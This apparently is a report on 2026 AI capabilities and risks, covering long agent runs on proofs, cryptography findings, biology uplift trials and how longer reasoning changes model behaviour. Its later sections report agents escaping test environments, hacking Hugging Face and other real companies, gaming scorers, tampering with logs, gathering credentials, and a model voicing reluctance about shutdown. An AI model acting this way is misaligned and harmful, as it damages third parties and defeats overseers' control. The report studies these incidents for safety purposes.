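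Human guidance mattered more here than in the other cases. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

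In an earlier attempt in August, an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic reports that it improved a related result as a by-product. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was then no closer to a proof.

### Keeping a long run on course

Long runs have also produced results outside mathematics. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing software, a model used up to a billion tokens on a project that would take an engineer weeks. That is many times what an average agent wrote in the Navier–Stokes run, so MirrorCode is better evidence that one model can keep making progress over a very long task. It also fits AISI's finding that tasks that take people longer need more tokens, though AISI's rule of thumb of billions of tokens for a week's work implies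 an even higher total.

More time does not help if the agents fail to coordinate. Anthropic's first attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, according to The Next Web, because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating. The failed runs supplied only about 7% of the final code, excluding automatically generated lines. In the successful run, according to Anthropic, the agents posted each theorem they needed in a shared graph and added its proof once the system had accepted one. An agent could then build on another's theorem without repeating or trusting the other agent's reasoning. This system is closer to the linked thinking in the Sable story than thousands of separate attempts are, but the links came from careful organisation of the work, not from a new scaling law.

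### Half an hour on the elliptic-curve seeds

The clearest result in cryptography took far less time. Widely used US standards for encryption and digital signatures rely on elliptic curves, which have the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" numbers behind some of these curves without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model traced the seeds, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock.

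This discovery makes deliberate tampering much less plausible and does not help anyone break the standards. People had searched for years, partly because they followed a false lead about a joke phrase. Once Claude had the right explanation, anyone could check it by running the generator and comparing its output with the published seeds. The hard part was finding the right idea, and thinking for several days about the wrong one would not have helped.

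A more serious announcement followed on 5 December. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

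This result is the most directly relevant to security, but it does not help show whether long thinking is dangerous. The companies have not disclosed how long the models worked, how many agents took part or what guidance people gave. The time taken to find a weakness also does not show how severe it is or whether it would be practical to exploit. The two companies' separate discoveries suggest that other developers with similar models could find the same weaknesses, so keeping the methods secret may gain only limited time.

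### Longer runs or newer models

The published figures show how little is known about the runs:

| Result in 2026 | Model | Length of run | Agents | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Internal Claude model | 11 days | Dozens | 6 billion |
| Navier–Stokes | Internal OpenAI model | 88 hours | 10,000 | 130 billion |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | Internal Claude model | Under 30 minutes | Not given | Not given |
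| Aaronson–Ambainis | Non-public Claude model | Proof on third day | Not given | Not given |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, version not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Unreleased models at both companies | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Some of these results would have been impossible in a short run by a single agent. At 41 tokens a second, the average rate in the Navier–Stokes run, one agent would need more than four years to write the six billion tokens that went into the Fermat proof. But some famous problems have been solved quickly. In July, Claude Fable 5 worked on the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old statement about polynomials, during the football World Cup final. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians have since verified its disproof. One short counterexample can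 disprove a conjecture, while a proof can require thousands of intermediate theorems. The length of a run therefore seems to depend partly on the length of the answer, which is a poor measure of how important or dangerous the answer is.

There is also good evidence that newer models made these results possible. OpenAI launched its effort on the Millennium problems partly because of what it called a "step change in performance of our internal model". On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the 1970s. It states that the permanent of a matrix is fundamentally harder to calculate than a similar quantity, the determinant. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the two proofs give different lower bounds on the size of the calculation, with Anthropic's slightly stronger. One company may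 have hurried to publish after the other, but it would be surprising for both to have a proof if the cause were one unusually long run.

The Riemann case is harder to interpret because OpenAI published a related result and Alpöge found a promising approach between the failed attempt in August and the proof in November. Anthropic may also have used a stronger model or far more computation. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes by giving an older model the same problem, harness and token budget as its successor.

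Public reports also favour the runs that worked. OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens in its September effort, of which about 170 billion went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. One of these was P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It remains open. Aaronson was surprised that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October did not include his conjecture, and he assumes the company had tried to prove it. If it had, PSI may have succeeded because of a better model, a longer run or a better harness.

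A different problem about elliptic curves shows the limits of search. The rank of a curve measures how many independent rational solutions it has. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 in about three months. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more record curves cannot prove that there is no limit. Settling the question requires a general argument, which more of the same searching may never produce.

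Newer models probably explain why these problems became solvable in 2026, while long runs let the models complete answers too large for a short attempt. The results surprised forecasters. A week before the Riemann proof, the estimated date for one on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2035, compared with the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters do not update their predictions continuously, so these dates may exaggerate the surprise. There had also been intermediate results, with OpenAI solving a fairly well-known geometry problem in May, Navier–Stokes in September and hundreds of smaller problems in October.

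### Why proofs suit long searches

Long searches work well for proofs because a computer can check each attempt. The proof checker Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, so it avoids the errors in choosing among answers that waste many attempts at other tasks. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a developer can discard the other 999 without reading them.

Checking also stops errors from accumulating. Under the p^t formula, a model that learns only at the end whether every step was right needs 1/p^t complete attempts on average. If a checker tests each step and the model can retry the ones that fail, it needs only t/p attempts at single steps. For 32 steps with a 50% chance of success at each, the comparison is:

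1 / 0.5³² ≈ 4.3 billion complete attempts

32 / 0.5 = 64 attempts at single steps

The benefit lasts beyond a single run. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how theorems that researchers add to Lean's library remain available for others to use in later proofs.

This calculation assumes the model already knows which steps to take. The Fermat agents had a known proof to follow, and they used about 97% of the 30,300 theorems they proved. On an open problem, Lean can confirm that an intermediate theorem is true, but not that it leads towards the solution. People must also check that the formal statement means what they intended. The mathematicians who verified the Riemann proof checked its statement as well as its steps.

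Some harmful work has similar advantages. A model can run an exploit on a copy of a program to see whether it works, and it can use calculation alone to test many ideas for breaking a code. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making better AI. Making better AI may be the most important of these uses, because it could speed up progress towards abilities that are hard to test directly. Williams thinks the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

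Most projects that would harm many people include steps that no program can check in advance, such as deceiving a particular person, remaining unnoticed for weeks or obtaining materials without attracting attention. A failed attempt at one of these steps can alert the victim, and even a successful one may give no clear sign that it worked. A failed attempt at a proof uses up only tokens and leaves the theorem unchanged for the next attempt.

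## Biology trials: test scores and what novices can do in a laboratory

Biologists usually have to carry out a procedure to learn whether it works, whereas mathematicians can check a proof by running a program. Researchers have also done more in biology than in any other field to test what people can do with a model's help, as well as what the model knows. AI models were already beating specialists on written tests before the first large laboratory trial of this kind. Most experts expected the trial to show a similar advantage, but it did not.

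### Written tests and their scoring

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from April 2025, consists of questions about practical problems in virus research. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties.

Each question lists several statements, and full credit requires identifying all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts averaged only 22.2%. Experts can score this low while judging most statements correctly. If a question has seven statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability q, the chance of full credit is about q⁷, so a score of 22% corresponds to judging 81% of the statements correctly. As with other all-or-nothing scores, a modest difference in knowledge can produce a large difference in results.

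Models also beat experts on other tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that experts scored 44% on questions about failed experiments, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that. In mid-2025, models began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs.

Such questions leave out part of the work, because the writer has already noticed that something went wrong and chosen the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory may fail to do this. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. It warns that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday evidence.

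### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. They include measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Opus 4 had not been shown to need these protections, but that Anthropic could not rule out the need.

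Anthropic's policy requires the stricter level if a model reaches a specified threshold of ability, or if the company has not yet established that the model is well below it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic prepared the measures early. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need them, but the company thought later models might increasingly need them.

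Part of the evidence came from a small trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the decision on Opus 4. In groups this small, one very able participant can noticeably change the average, and a good plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

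Epoch AI judged that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the tests made the risk plausible and could not show whether physical obstacles would stop amateurs.

Several other companies also added layers of protection. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart, and its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one and more than seven hours to defeat those of the other. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system AISI tested. Stronger safeguards therefore delay skilled users and deter less skilled ones, except on open-weight models.

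### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, comparing those who had several AI models with those who had only the internet. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

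The headline result was that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4-fold. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Under the seven-statement assumption, this means they judged 83% of statements correctly with models and 65% without.

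Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI models, so the comparison does not show that the novices had become more capable than experts. Access to models gave no advantage on one task, for which Zhang and colleagues had given every human participant the key scientific paper. That paper may have supplied much of what participants would otherwise have got from a model.

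AISI's results for written plans are consistent with this. The odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used leading models as for people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group succeeded, about 54% of the group with a model would succeed.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

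The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI models were the leading ones of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

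The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models and five without them managed it. The contrast with the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues is large:

| Task | Novices with models | Novices with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Written test on human pathogens | 41.3% | 10.4% |
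| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The best evidence that models help in the laboratory comes from growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without (P = 0.025). However, this was one of several comparisons, and the test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only a difference in the models' favour, so the evidence is weaker than that P value would normally indicate.

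Models also seem to have helped people get further into the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. These results are not independent, because a person who gets far in a task has also completed its earlier steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, but a fourfold benefit like the one in written tests is very unlikely for these models and users.

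For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results, and almost all of them predicted more success than there was. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, were closest, at 8% and 16%.

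### Wrong advice

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reanalyzed the participants' conversations and notebooks and showed that one cause of the trial's result was that the models often gave bad advice. The biosecurity group SecureBio published their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, with the research institute RAND in November 2026. Another possible cause is that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text, however good the text is.

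In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable way to join them before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones, and in their final attempt, only 29 used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the physical work was about 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

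Even with a workable plan, 17 of 29 people failed to complete the DNA task. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those 29, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If the additional people were also as likely as the others to complete the other two core tasks, overall completion would have doubled to about 10%. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who recognised bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work.

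More compute should help with this problem more than any other in the trial, because choosing the pieces requires no laboratory work and a model with suitable software can check its design before the experiment starts. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. Those are new models, however, so the improvement does not show whether the older ones would have found the right answer by thinking longer.

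### Hands, experiments and users

Better advice does not directly give a novice steady hands or a practised eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Yet more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, a task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because it requires hands-on skill. The need for such skill is an obstacle, but its size varies between tasks, and even specialists can misjudge it.

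Extra thinking time can do little to correct a clumsy movement that is never shown to the model. Training could help more if it produced models that monitor the work and correct mistakes as they happen. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Trained scientists also seem to get less help from AI with physical work than with other work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers used AI heavily but benefited less from it in the laboratory.

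Slow feedback also limits novices. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test in biomedical research as slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose an experiment takes a week and succeeds 10% of the time. A person who runs eight in a row has a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁸). If better advice raises the success rate to 30%, the chance becomes 94%. More thinking between experiments could therefore help a good deal, but it cannot make cells grow faster, so time would still limit the number of experiments.

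It is also unclear how well models use the results they get. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the scoring criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost identical scores, although GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35. These are different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking time. The low scores may exaggerate the agents' weakness, because the researchers reworked tasks that proved too easy, and a laboratory's own decision is not always the best one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it.

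People have similar trouble getting knowledge out of a model. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model scored 49% on its own, while novices with access to models scored 25%. A novice may ask the wrong question or fail to recognise which of two conflicting answers is right.

Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how heavily participants used models and their success at growing cells. But nobody used much computation by current standards. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 3% of what AISI allowed for a single attempt at a hacking exercise, so the trial did not test large thinking budgets. Larger budgets might have helped with the DNA designs, which software can check, but AISI's researchers found almost no gain from longer thinking on medical questions, where the model had no such feedback.

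Newer training may help inexperienced users more than longer thinking does. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written questions than 2026 models are. Novices don't need to write clear questions if the model can work out what they need.

### Too few successes to measure

The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect on the core tasks. Active Site had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance with the same kind of test.

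More compute can fix this problem only indirectly. If newer models helped many more people finish, a trial of the same size would detect the difference more easily. Otherwise, researchers need more participants, longer trials or measures of partial progress. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. A co-author argues in METR's post that skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once participants have been recruited.

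Time is a harder constraint, because companies released four new leading models while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. He says this works only if companies can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which they cannot do once anyone can download its parameters.

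### Evidence on newer models

No one appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The latest trial with people again tested written plans rather than laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small study in which novices wrote plans for a hypothetical biological weapons project using either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work in a laboratory.

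Comparing two AI models shows whether releasing Beam adds danger beyond what people can already obtain, but it does not estimate uplift over the internet alone. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Other evidence suggests, but does not establish, that current models would help novices more. AISI reported in December 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that heavier users succeeded more often. It published no success rates or comparison with an internet-only group, and the heavier users may simply have been more determined. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live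 virus. Accurate guidance removes one cause of failure in Active Site's trial, but the review's finding does not show how many novices could follow that guidance.

### From a better trial result to actual harm

The evidence for mid-2025 favors the view that test scores exaggerate the danger. Models that beat nearly all virologists on a written test did not measurably increase the number of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks. The trial was also easier than a real project, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the process into separate tasks, which nobody had to combine into a complete project.

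Their critics reasonably reply that the trial may understate the current danger. Wrong advice caused many of the failures, and newer models give better advice. A real attacker might also have more experience or more than eight weeks. The trial left out teams of experts, who are better at asking questions and spotting errors. It provides a baseline for results from 2026 models, but it cannot show that the danger from those models is still low.

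Forecasters who saw the results expected slow change. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But forecasters have often underestimated how fast models would improve on benchmarks. Parry and colleagues also collected these predictions before the 2026 reanalysis showed how much bad advice had contributed to the results.

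They also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results. If a repeat of the trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in the laboratory would roughly double the initial estimate, because the trial does not test most of what separates a novice's success from an outbreak. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that narrowed after the forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts.

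## Whether longer thinking changes how models behave

In the biology trials, any danger came from what a person might do with a model's help. An AI system can also cause harm without a malicious user if it acts in ways nobody intended. More thinking time could make such behavior rarer by giving a model more chances to notice mistakes, or more common by giving it more chances to find ways around restrictions. Experiments in 2025 and early 2026 found both effects. In 2026, models being tested also broke into the systems of real companies during runs that lasted many hours.

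### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on tasks designed to find out when extra reasoning makes answers worse. In one setup, they asked for a set amount of reasoning, from none to many thousands of tokens. In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

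In the simplest task, the model read that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant puzzles about numbers, and had to say how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the question contained five distractions and the model chose how long to reason. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. On another task, predicting students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led several models to give too little weight to study time and too much to sleep and stress. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

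These tasks show that extra reasoning can lower accuracy, but not that it usually does. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests did not fall. The declines were often larger when models determined their own reasoning length, and a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to keep writing, so the error may cause the long answer rather than result from it.

Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of questions about AI risk. On one set, about how a model would feel if people switched it off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with much more. o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and R1 stayed at about 71%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any sense of self-preservation. With extensive reasoning, it often described a reluctance to stop operating but questioned whether it was genuine.

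Most of the other safety results were flat or noisy. The researchers focused on this set because its trends were clear, but with 15 sets and several models, a few clear trends could appear by chance. Picking one of two printed answers is also very different from resisting a shutdown. The evidence suggests only that a model's safety test results at one reasoning length may not hold at another.

### Consistent and erratic failure

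A model that fails in the same way every time poses a different problem from one that fails unpredictably. Consistent failure may mean that the model is pursuing the wrong aim, while erratic failure is more like an industrial accident. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting the average error into two parts:

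error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Their programming tasks give a simple example. Suppose a model's code passes a particular check with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Then:

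error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

The erratic share of the error is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the probability that the model passes the check. A model that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. One that fails half the time has an error of 0.5, half of it erratic, and one that fails 10% of the time has an error of 0.1, 90% of it erratic. The erratic share can rise simply because a model has improved, even though both kinds of error have become smaller.

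Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The erratic share was higher on questions that led models to reason for longer, and on programming tasks that took more actions. Those tasks are also harder, but by the arithmetic above, a lower pass rate should make errors on a single check more consistent, so the formula alone does not explain the trend. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was also much more erratic, with about the same accuracy.

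By contrast, deliberately raising the thinking budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced the erratic share for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning is therefore a warning sign, but raising the budget does not necessarily make a model more erratic.

When Hägele and colleagues used parallel compute to generate and average up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. If a model starts with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.03 and the total error from 0.40 to 0.13. Most of the remaining error is bias, which is consistent across answers. Averaging is also possible only when a user can collect several answers before acting.

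Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were at least as erratic as smaller ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers. They warn that if training rewards the wrong behaviour, consistent errors could make up most of models' errors as models improve.

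More compute makes a model with a consistently wrong aim more dangerous, because the model can plan better to achieve it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about this case. But a few tests should reveal such an aim, unless the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Rare, erratic failures are easier to miss. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has only a 1% chance of showing it, while a million runs by users would produce about 100 cases.

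### Resistance to manipulation

Extra thinking can also help a model resist people who try to trick it into breaking its rules. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against various attacks of this kind. In many cases, but with important exceptions, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. OpenAI had not trained the models against these attacks.

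*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models. But when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, more thinking consistently made the models less robust. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so longer thinking may protect these models least, and their developers also have the least control over who uses them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so longer reasoning can strengthen safety training but is a poor substitute for it.

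### The intrusion into Hugging Face

These experiments mostly used short tasks and older models. The best evidence on newer models working for many hours comes from a series of accidents.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult security tasks. It had turned off many of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, mostly running on the internal model, escaped the closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks.

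The agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up an improvised message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

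METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a method of cheating that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs. Much of this work was pointless because most agents already had the answer that OpenAI's scorer required and were trying to pass a further check that OpenAI's version did not include.

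The agents behaved consistently in some ways and erratically in others. Hundreds of them pursued the same unintended goal of getting a passing score by any available means. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the behavior people fear from AI systems, seeking power because it helps with almost any goal, although the agents' original goal came from a test. But the agents also blocked one another's work, and some refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical. One agent paused to consider whether it had permission to attack a real company, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

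There had been warnings since May, when agents began leaving one another messages during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI identified its role in the intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused some reinforcement learning and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside investigators looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI's account of the earlier training has had less independent scrutiny.

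### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and by September it had found four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. The four cases involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

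Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

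In July, Anthropic called the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because in their written reasoning the models treated the real internet as part of the exercise. In September, after learning more, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It attributed their conduct to biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the targets were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to conceal what the models had done.

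Anthropic's experiments with the Mythos 5 run offer the best evidence that a model's behavior can change over a long run. When separate copies of the model saw the run's evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881, and later to nearly zero.

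A reminder to stay within the task's limits also quickly became less effective. The model stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted the reminder immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other cases it studied in depth.

The effect seems to depend more on what the model has already written and done than on how much computation it has used. The harness twice replaced the earlier history with a summary. The model's acknowledgement of possible harm fell almost to zero after the first summary but rose to about 40% after the second. Three turns are also a tiny part of a run with nearly two thousand actions. If the accumulated text is the cause, developers may be able to reduce the problem without shortening the run, by repeating instructions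 or changing how the harness summarises the history.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If acceptable behavior counts as passing a check, then by the earlier formula 20% of Mythos 5's error is erratic, compared with 70% for the newer models. The newer models fail less often but less predictably, which fits the pattern Hägele and colleagues describe. However, Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behavior on real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

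### GPT-6 Astra in simulations

AISI found similar problems in its own tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in July every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Later that month, AISI had an accident of its own. Willison quotes its finding of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts, some aimed at real people and organisations. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use it.

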